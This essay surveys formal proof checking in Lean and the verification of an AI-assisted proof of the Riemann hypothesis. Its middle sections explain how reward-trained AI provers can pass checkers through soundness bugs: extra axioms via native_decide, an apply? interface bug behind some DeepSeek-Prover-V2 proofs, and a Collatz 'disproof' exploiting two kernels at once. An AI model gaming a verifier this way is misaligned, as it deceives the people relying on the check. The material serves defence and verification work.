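The general argument is that no tool can fully check whether a formal statement matches what somebody meant, even if better tools could prevent all of these examples. A kernel compares formal objects, and an intention isn't one. Before a machine can compare a theorem with an intention, a person has to write the intention in formal language. The result is another formal statement, and somebody can ask whether that one is right. Fukui calls faithfulness a matter of the relation "between symbols and intentions", which no machine can settle on its own.

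Comparator, the Lean tool that matches a submitted theorem against a trusted statement, can't check that the trusted statement means what it is supposed to mean. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks on it. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that another program, which does the same matching as Comparator, confirmed the five main theorems against a reference file. This rules out that Claude, which Alpöge worked with, had proved something else, but it can't show that the reference file states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. If someone wrote a second reference file to check the first, the second would need checking too.

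A formal definition may match an informal idea beyond reasonable doubt even if nobody can prove that it does. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, discusses an example from computer science. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing formally defined what it means to compute something. The claim that their definitions capture the ordinary idea of an algorithm can't be proved, because the ordinary idea is informal. People trust the definitions because they have held up in use, and Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no counterexample that anyone has seriously proposed.

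People came to trust the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way. The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. It is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The function has no value at 1, where it becomes infinite. Lean requires a function to return something for every input, so at 1 Mathlib's zeta function returns a number that nobody had chosen.

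According to Fukui, Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the value assigned to the zeta function at s = 1. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98. Mathlib's statement now excludes s = 1 explicitly. As in Buzzard's version of Fermat, the problem was a special case that mathematicians rule out without thinking about it.

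Experts in both Lean and number theory had examined the theorem's statement years before the proof existed, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could rely on that statement when they certified the proof. Fukui describes these experts as the theorem's effective referees, although they couldn't have known what the proof would be.

Sutherland also linked the theorem to statements that don't mention the zeta function at all. One comes from Jeffrey Lagarias, who proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the following holds for every positive whole number n:

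σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the whole numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the divisors add up to 28, and the right side is about 28.3. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can look at this inequality instead, which uses only whole numbers, exponentials and logarithms.

So the regress stopped at a short statement that people could read and agree on. It stops in the same place in ordinary mathematics, where a referee reading a theorem in English also depends on sharing the author's sense of the words. The argument from intention proves that some human reading is unavoidable, which Miranda accepts, but it doesn't prove that people must read a lot.

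Defenders of machine checking give two reasons why it leaves people less to review. First, reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. Buzzard, for example, spent five minutes on the statement of the counterexample to Grothendieck's question. Second, a definition needs reviewing only once. Any later theorem about the zeta function can use Mathlib's existing definition, and each use tests it, because people who build on a wrong definition tend to find that they can't prove familiar facts.

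These replies work best for famous problems. Fukui notes that nobody writes down the statements of most theorems in advance, and thinks that a statement chosen by the person who proves it "deserves more scrutiny, not less". He would like a public register of open problems with agreed formal statements. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection is an early version, and includes Fukui's magic square problem. For other theorems, how well the replies work depends largely on how often translators get statements wrong, which researchers have begun to measure.

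### Thurston and the first 10,000 primes

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote the essay most often quoted for the view that mathematics aims at understanding. He wrote it partly to defend himself. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed that mathematicians label speculative work and keep it apart from proved results. They used Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as a cautionary example, and complained of "beautiful but insufficient hints". *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) observes that people who quote his reply often forget this background.

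In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He compares counting theorems to what beginners do with computers when they print the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't want the list. He interprets the controversy over the four-colour theorem in the same way. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the people who objected wanted a proof they could understand, and that few of them doubted the result.

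Thurston illustrates what understanding involves with the derivative from school calculus. A person can think of it as the slope of a tangent, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols, or what a curve looks like under a microscope. There are many more ways, and a mathematician benefits from having several. Thurston thinks the differences between them begin to vanish when someone writes them as precise formal definitions. If he is right, a formal proof can be complete and still leave out much of what a mathematician would want from it.

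Thurston also had some evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published the most important ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thought there were still good problems to work on. He blamed papers that assumed too much background, and the lack of anything left for other people to gain, since they wanted understanding of their own and credit for theorems.

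This is one man's recollection, and we can't tell from it whether people left because the papers were hard or because they would have had to compete with Thurston. But Thurston's theorems were correct, and the subject still lost people. A company that publishes hundreds of results at once could have the same effect on many subjects.

Thurston called formalization "a very big but very worthwhile project" and expected mathematicians to use proof assistants routinely. He also wrote that formal proofs were, for the time being, out of reach and mostly irrelevant, because mathematicians already had good ways to check one another. That judgement is now out of date, but his view of what mathematics is for doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

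Thurston's confidence in informal checking was open to challenge even in 1994. He cited Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had come to believe from its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the details were still unsettled in December 1993 and that only the details could be authoritative. The gap in Wiles's first proof showed that they were right about the details, although the experts were right that the approach would work.

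Jaffe and Quinn also valued proofs as a source of techniques for other problems, and a proof that nobody can follow is a poor source of them. So even the defenders of rigour in that debate wanted more from a proof than a guarantee that the result is correct. But mathematicians differ about this. In *As Thurston Says* (2020), Hanna and Larvor compared Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital tools, and found a very different picture of what mathematicians do. Thurston's popularity with philosophers and teachers therefore doesn't show that he speaks for mathematicians in general.

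### Theorems as evidence of ideas

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues that the profession rewarded theorems as a proxy for understanding. Understanding is hard to measure, while a theorem is either proved or not. Humans nearly always needed new concepts to prove a hard theorem, so a committee that rewarded the theorem was indirectly rewarding the concepts.

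He uses his own career as an example. He made his name by solving a well-known conjecture in his field. The key to the solution was a definition he had written for another paper, which he never submitted to a journal. He thinks the definition was better mathematics than the theorem, but the profession rewarded him for the theorem.

If AI can prove theorems without producing usable concepts, a new proof is no longer a reliable proxy for new understanding. Bessis maintains that unintelligible proofs "aren't accretive", meaning that later mathematicians can't build on them, even if they are correct. He points to Math Inc.'s formal proof about sphere packing. Its 200,000 lines had not been turned into the general definitions and results that a library such as Mathlib needs, which must fit together. Alex Kontorovich calls that work "canonization". Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into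 a layer that people understand and a layer he calls "Mathslop", made up of results known to be true through proofs that no human has ever understood.

He concedes that unintelligible formal proofs may still have considerable value, and that machines will probably learn to do the canonizing one day. These concessions make his claim weaker than his title suggests. He is describing what AI systems could do in April 2026, which doesn't imply that human mathematicians will always be needed.

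In the same essay, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and asked what mathematicians would say. Alpöge's proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, written three days after the proof's release, Bessis (2026) says he had already begun to expect such a proof, possibly as early as 2027 or 2028. He calls the end of the old system "both a first-order disaster and a near-miracle".

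### Asking why, and taking Lean's word

Maksym Radziwill of New York University made Thurston's objection on the day of the release. In an email quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he agreed that if the symbols are right and follow the rules, they form a valid proof. But mathematicians, like other scientists, ask "why?", and in his view the Lean code "doesn't answer it at all". The four-page note that Alpöge had published with the code did not help, because he found some of its statements nonsensical.

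His objection does not cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis, and it matters more to some people than to others. The certificate may satisfy an engineer or cryptographer who needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it offers very little to a number theorist who hopes to adapt the method to another problem.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, asks what a person knows after Lean has accepted a proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives in only when forced to, and he sees Lean as a mechanized version of that sceptic.

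Friedman thinks people lose something when they don't do the doubting themselves. He borrows Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to picture a line crossing it three times will fail, and will see from the attempt why the claim is true. Someone who only learns that a machine has accepted the claim doesn't gain this understanding. Friedman therefore wouldn't say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

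By that standard, though, mathematicians know very little of what they use. Thurston recalled that as a student he was suspicious of how mathematicians cited theorems they might never have read in full. He came to accept the practice because he could ask people, who would either explain the proof or send him to someone who could. Relying on Lean is safer in one respect, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. But when Alpöge released his proof, there was nobody to ask, because by his own account he had not yet mastered the argument.

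An older version of this objection does make a prediction, which has not held up well. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from people reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and that formal verification could not replace this process. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof before people had done much of this. Fukui concludes that De Millo and his colleagues were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about what form the social process would take. People now argue about the statement and rerun the checks.

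### Whether explanation can come later

Defenders of machine checking can agree that understanding matters but argue that it can come after a proof is checked. In their announcement, the communities said they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Three days after the communities certified the proof, three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its aims. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why.

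Formalizing a proof can help people understand it. When Johan Commelin's team formalized Peter Scholze's theorem, they simplified the argument as they went. Scholze, quoted in slides from Lean (2026), described the software as an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the proof. Before the recent advances, Buzzard argued in *What is the point of computers?* (2022) that proof assistants would help people communicate and teach mathematics.

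A formally verifiable proof can even come with an explanation. Before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a research version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude also supplied a formally verifiable proof, and that two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a concise note for experts.

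The four-colour theorem is the main evidence that explaining a proven theorem may take a very long time. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) says people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice, half a century after Appel and Haken's proof. It also imagines a machine producing an opaque but valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. The theorem would no longer have been in doubt, but mathematicians would still have needed to find the ideas that make Wiles's proof important. They might also have had less reason to look, because mathematicians usually get much less credit for explaining somebody else's theorem than for solving an open problem, as Wiles did.

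Bessis thinks this is already happening. Members of the Mathlib community had spent years formalizing the sphere packing results when Math Inc. announced it had finished first, and he sees no reward for cleaning up the company's work. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal proof, advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that AI companies were less likely to destroy. If Bessis and Massot are right, the obstacle is how the profession gives credit, which mathematicians could change. An AI system might write the explanation instead, but for Fukui the debt would remain until people could use the ideas.

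### Where the positions part

People on all sides agree that a sound kernel can establish that a proof is valid. Much of what divides them turns on questions of fact:

1. Can an AI system that gains by passing the check get a false theorem past it? If this is easy, the claim that nobody has to trust the author fails, even when the statement is perfect.
2. How often do formal statements say something other than what people intended, and how often does anyone notice? Training can tolerate many such errors. A mathematician relying on one particular theorem can't.
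3. How much does a person have to read to know what a theorem says? Miranda's argument needs the answer to be much less than the proof, including for theorems about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define.
4. How much AI mathematics comes with a machine-checked proof of its main result? Human graders are still the bottleneck for the rest.
5. Do people come to understand proofs that first appear as code, and how long does it take? If it usually happens within months, Radziwill's complaint is about a delay. If it takes as long as the four-colour theorem, Bessis's second layer will grow quickly.
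6. Can anything other than human judgement pick out the results worth having? Fukui expects well-chosen questions to become scarcer than correct proofs, and a kernel gives no help in choosing them.

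## Whether the checker can be trusted when an AI is trying to pass it

If Lean accepted an AI system's proof of even one falsehood, there would no longer be a good case for relying on the system's proofs. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the system could use that proof to prove anything else. A flaw in a kernel that allows this is called a soundness bug.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. AI was also writing more and longer Lean proofs, and some people began to wonder whether an agent might look for a bug instead of proving the theorem.

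### What a Lean user has to trust

Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is trusting Lean's rules, the program that applies them, any extra axioms, and the computer that ran the check.

The rules are the least likely of these to fail. Most mathematicians are content to build on ZFC, a standard list of axioms for set theory. Earlier work extended ZFC with the assumption that infinitely many very large infinite sets exist, and showed that Lean's rules are free of contradiction exactly if this extended theory is. Two systems can both be free of contradiction and still prove different statements, but Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showed that Lean and the extended theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture are statements of this kind, so a mathematician who accepts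 the extended theory has no reason to distrust Lean's rules about them.

The kernel is a program, so it can contain programming mistakes. Its code can skip a step that its rules require, even if the rules themselves are correct.

Extra axioms can greatly increase the amount of code a user has to trust. Some proofs depend on calculations too long for the kernel to work through. For these, the tactic native_decide compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. The user then has to trust Lean's entire compiler as well as its kernel.

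In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) how a bug in Lean could make a bogus proof look valid. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, its staff found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. They used the mismatch to write a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fit in a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The kernel had worked correctly, and anyone who printed the axioms would have seen a fourth one, from native_decide, next to the usual three. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

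Building a Lean file can run code written by its author, because tactics are programs and a file can define its own. This is why Kevin Buzzard looked through an AI-written file for commands that might wipe his hard drive. The code also runs in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious program can interfere with the result of the check without finding any mistake in the kernel's logic.

### Why a rewarded prover finds flaws

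A system trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs gets the same reward for a real proof as for anything else Lean accepts. Suppose that on some hard problem it finds a real proof once in 10,000 attempts and exploits a flaw in the checker once in 1,000. Training will then reinforce exploiting the flaw ten times as often as finding the proof, even if the system has no intent to cheat. A proof of a falsehood also solves every problem in the training set, whereas a real proof usually solves only one. And if a statement is false, the system can earn the reward for proving it only by exploiting a flaw.

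The best-known example is DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three of its claimed proofs to a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. A tactic called apply?, which searches for known results that might finish a proof, could report success without the usual warning about an unfinished proof, even though no theorem had gone through the kernel in the normal way. One of the three proofs was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level contest problems. The other two were for Putnam problems and came from the model's smaller, 7-billion-parameter version. The fault was in Lean's interface, so a perfect kernel would not have prevented it.

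Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but three proofs are not much evidence for such a broad claim. Breitner, who has spent much of 2026 on this problem, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

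These observations are compatible, because a model can trigger a bug without looking for one. But a successful exploit looks like a valid proof until somebody rechecks it, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### The Collatz "disproof"

In March 2026, researchers using Claude found seven proofs of falsehood in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel.

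Lean's developers patched a soundness bug on July 22, four months after the system's clean result. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that the halving and tripling procedure eventually reaches 1 from any positive whole number. Kumar's file had no holes, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

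De Moura's account of what followed, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), gives the dates:

- **July 25:** Kumar published the file.
- **July 28:** Kiran Gopinathan boiled it down to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the patched version of Lean has the same date.
- **August 1:** De Moura published his account.

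The kernel's bug went unfixed for about three days after the file appeared. It was a missing check in the code for nested inductive types, which are data types defined using collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Lean's rules required the check, but the kernel left out part of it, which the repair adds. De Moura therefore calls it an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's ordinary interface did make the check, so a mathematician typing in a proof would not have hit the bug by accident. A program had to bypass the interface to reach it.

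The Collatz conjecture is famous, and decades of computer searches had found no counterexample, so mathematicians had good reason to suspect a disproof was wrong. A false lemma in an obscure subject might have gone unexamined for much longer.

The developers then looked for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, lists a dozen kernel changes. Five fix soundness problems, including those Hulin and Kumar had exposed. De Moura published a second account on August 24, this one about the bug hunt.

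A kernel bug does less lasting damage to the literature than a referee's mistake, because anyone can run old proofs through the repaired kernel and see which ones fail. This takes computing time but no new mathematical judgement. Rechecking helps less if a developer has been using the faulty kernel to train a prover. It would show which rewards were undeserved, but the prover would already have learned from them.

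### Exporting the proof and comparing the statement

Lean's developers recommend that anyone checking a possibly dishonest proof first separate it from the code that produced it. The user builds the file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer. Another program then writes out the resulting definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data, which a checker can read without running any of it. A kernel in a clean process then checks the data.

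This export protects against Hulin's bug and against code that tampers with a running kernel, but it did not stop Kumar's file, whose exported proof still triggered the flaw.

Comparator combines the export with a check on what the file claims to prove. Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO wrote it. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a discussion that December, called it a beta version at best, and Lean FRO's *About* page dates its launch to June 2026. The user supplies a "challenge" file containing the theorem with a hole where the proof should be, and the prover supplies a "solution" file. As Lean's *Comparator* page describes it, the tool then does the following:

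1. It builds and exports the challenge file inside a sandbox.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It confirms that the theorem has the same statement in both, along with every definition the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on the user's list, which are normally the standard three.
5. It passes the exported solution to Lean's kernel and, if the user asks, to nanoda as well.

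The third step is there because a statement can mislead even someone who reads it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that changes the meaning of a familiar symbol and then proves an equation that looks plainly false. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the equation is true under the new meaning. Printing the theorem and its axioms reveals nothing odd. Comparator rejects the file because the definition behind the symbol differs from the one in the challenge.

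The fourth step rules out the Trail of Bits "proof", which needed an extra axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator for benchmarks but say it does not deal with the bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. That seems too pessimistic, because if a theorem had never properly passed through the kernel, the exported file should have contained no complete proof for Comparator to accept.

To rely on Comparator, the user has to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have built the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the build could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also be secure and the kernel correct. If the user turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

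Xena describes some people who think that a paper with Lean code must be right, and others who think that, after the soundness bug, Lean's acceptance of AI-written code is very little evidence that it is right. Buzzard himself thinks the code is an important signal, but only after someone has run some tests on it.

### How much a second checker adds

Independent checkers work very well against accidents. Suppose that one bad proof in 1,000 happens to slip past a given checker. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a bad proof slips past k of them is

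(1/1000)ᵏ

which is one in a million for two checkers and one in a billion for three.

An AI system searching for flaws doesn't depend on such luck, because it can look for a bug in each checker separately and then write a single proof that triggers all of them. This works only if every checker has a usable bug. If each has an independent 10% chance of having one, the risk for k checkers is 0.1ᵏ, or 1% for two and 0.1% for three. Each extra checker now divides the risk by 10 instead of 1,000.

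The chances may not be independent either. Suppose that there is a 2% chance of a problem that affects every checker at once, such as a mistake in code they have all copied. If each checker still has a 10% chance overall, the risk that all k fail is about

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082ᵏ

For three checkers this is just over 2%, about 20 times the figure for independent checkers. Adding more checkers cannot bring it below 2%.

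The numbers are invented, but the Collatz case shows both problems. The two checkers had unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check that Nanoda made, but Nanoda failed to verify a name in a different part of the proof. Kumar's file exploited both bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a proof using the kernel bug could also exploit unrelated bugs in another checker.

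The timing was also suspicious. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the file passed only because an old copy of nanoda checked it. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find bugs like these had just become available. If the model had seen the report, or if Breitner is right, a single outside cause made both checkers vulnerable in the same few weeks. A calculation that treats their chances of failure as independent leaves out such a cause.

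De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, since defeating it took two distinct bugs, but that users need the current version of both kernels. A third checker would not necessarily have helped. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a translation of the official code.

Results from Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers against one another, show that different checkers' mistakes can cluster on the same proof. In late November 2026, the site was running 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the other checkers accepted at least one, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances, and six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof. If the 29 mistakes had been spread at random across the invalid proofs, the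 chance of six checkers accepting the same one would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

Mistakes cluster partly because some of Lean's rules are harder to program than others, and partly because some checkers are related. Two of the six that failed together are the slow and fast versions of one program, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* page describes a checker adapted from nanoda's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* page says that another of the six was written entirely by an AI agent running on Claude Code. If a few AI models write most new checkers, those checkers may well repeat one another's mistakes. The number of checkers therefore overstates the protection they provide, and passing the arena's tests shows only that a checker avoids the mistakes somebody thought to test for.

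Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that storing complete proofs for a second checker is worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the independent checker failed.

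Paulson also thinks that storing complete proofs led to the Collatz bug. Proof assistants that store them tend to build a great deal into their kernels, including the inductive types where the bug was. Isabelle belongs to a tradition that builds in as little as possible and derives the rest. In that tradition, the programming language stops any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so there is no need to store the proof. Paulson does not claim that Isabelle is immune, and mentions that people have found soundness bugs there too.

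Paulson makes a good point about large kernels, but his case against stored proofs is weaker when the prover may be hostile. Without a stored proof, a user has to rely on a verdict reached in the same process as the prover's own code. With one, the user can run a different checker on a different machine, and can recheck the proof later if a faulty checker is repaired. An up-to-date nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, so the second checker worked better than Paulson's comparison to a spare car suggests.

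### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Breitner thought the real answer was to prove a checker correct. Carneiro had already started on this with lean4lean, but his consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the part of the program that had the Collatz bug. De Moura says Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to finish the proof.

Breitner's work on Lean in the summer of 2026 led to con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

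The theorem about con-leche is that any collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set. A statement that has a proof becomes a set with at least one element, and False becomes the empty set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of False, because the empty set would then have an element. Unlike tests and extra checkers, the theorem rules out every programming mistake that would let a falsehood through, including mistakes nobody has thought of.

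The guarantee depends on three other things:

- **The set theory has to be consistent.** The proof assumes this. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so an assumption of some sort is unavoidable.
- **The proof about con-leche has to be valid.** Lean's official kernel checked it, which is slightly circular, since doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. But the proof is a fixed object that other checkers can examine too.
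- **The compiled program has to behave as its source code says.** A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the supporting code that runs alongside the program, could still produce a wrong verdict.

The compiler was the main remaining concern, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs share a design, so they are not independent in the way that nanoda and the official kernel are. But they use different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug.

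Verification has not made checking slow. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Both new checkers decline some files. In the arena's tests, they declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, and classified the rest correctly. Declining a valid proof is inconvenient, but it doesn't let in a false theorem.

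Since October 2026 Lean has included four additional proof checkers: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. Adding `--paranoid` also runs those four checkers and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted instead of risking a wrong answer. Most users will never need this much checking, but people used con-leche in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

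After these changes, getting a false theorem past Lean is much harder than it was in July, at least for users who run the full set of checks. The official kernel, nanoda and two verified programs would now all have to accept its proof. Someone who only looks for blue check marks in an editor has almost none of this protection.

### A flaw in the kernel and a flaw in the statement

Programmers can repair a kernel without reading any mathematics, but repairs and extra checkers can't fix a misstated theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the same distinction for benchmarks, noting that reviewing the problems will not repair a kernel and that banning risky tactics will not restore a missing hypothesis.

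Lean's documentation for Comparator gives an example in which the prover must fill in part of the statement to be proved. A user who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true asks for a proposition and a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The user expects the proposition to be "true" or "false", but a prover can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. Every checker will accept this proof, and the documentation tells users to have an additional verifier, possibly a human, check such answers.

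## How a proof that no one understood was accepted in a day

A month after Lean began to ship with verified checkers, mathematicians urgently needed them. On the morning of November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He also published an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The news came out in a tweet by Scott Armstrong, a mathematical physicist in Paris.

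A referee would have had good reasons to set the claim aside. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently expected a proof around 2035. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before, so the company had an interest in good news, though Alpöge rejects any cynical reading of the timing. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified the proof the next day.

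### What Alpöge released

The archive contains 175,187 files, about 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, which passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

The files end in five theorems. Two state the Riemann hypothesis, written slightly differently. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which do for the primes in a sequence such as 7, 17, 27, 37, … what the zeta function does for all primes. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the claim that their zeros also lie on the line with real part 1/2. Mathematicians sometimes use that name for much larger families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

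Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), breaks the argument into three steps:

1. A long piece of number theory gives an upper bound for a weighted count of primes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the count would have to break this bound somewhere. So there is no such zero.
3. The interesting zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. A zero to the left, with real part 0.4, say, would have a partner to the right with real part 0.6. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left either.

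Number theorists understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a technique for carrying information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. Bounding the count of primes up to x takes a chain of about √x lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain that long.

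### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean project. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The communities answered these questions in order in their certificate. Andrew Sutherland kept a timed log of most of the underlying checks.

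Only the first question required anyone to read mathematics, and experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in a journal 16 months before the proof. Alpöge proved that statement instead of writing his own. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with his release, so experts had not vetted them beforehand, and the communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published his own check, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), which explains why the other statements are also correctly formalized.

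Sutherland answered the second question shortly before noon in Boston on the day of the release, when all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article by Jay (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the build took 21 hours on a high-end Amazon cloud machine, so Sutherland presumably used a lot of hardware. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon compiled the code a few hours after Sutherland. By the next day dozens of people had done so, and their builds produced the same exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files underneath the proof matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a doctored copy of the library.

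The answer to the third question came from Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, which used a volunteer-written reference file that imports only Mathlib. Con-leche's comparison finished at 21:19 UTC on the first day. The five theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The fourth question took the most computing. Sutherland had these results by 22:05 UTC on November 20:

| Checker | What it read | Finished (UTC) | Result |
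|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | every file, one by one | about 18:17 | accepted |
| nanoda | the exported proof | 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads | accepted |
| con-leche, newest version | the exported proof | 21:19, after 3 minutes on 64 threads | accepted |
| lean4lean | every file, one by one | about 21:55 | accepted |
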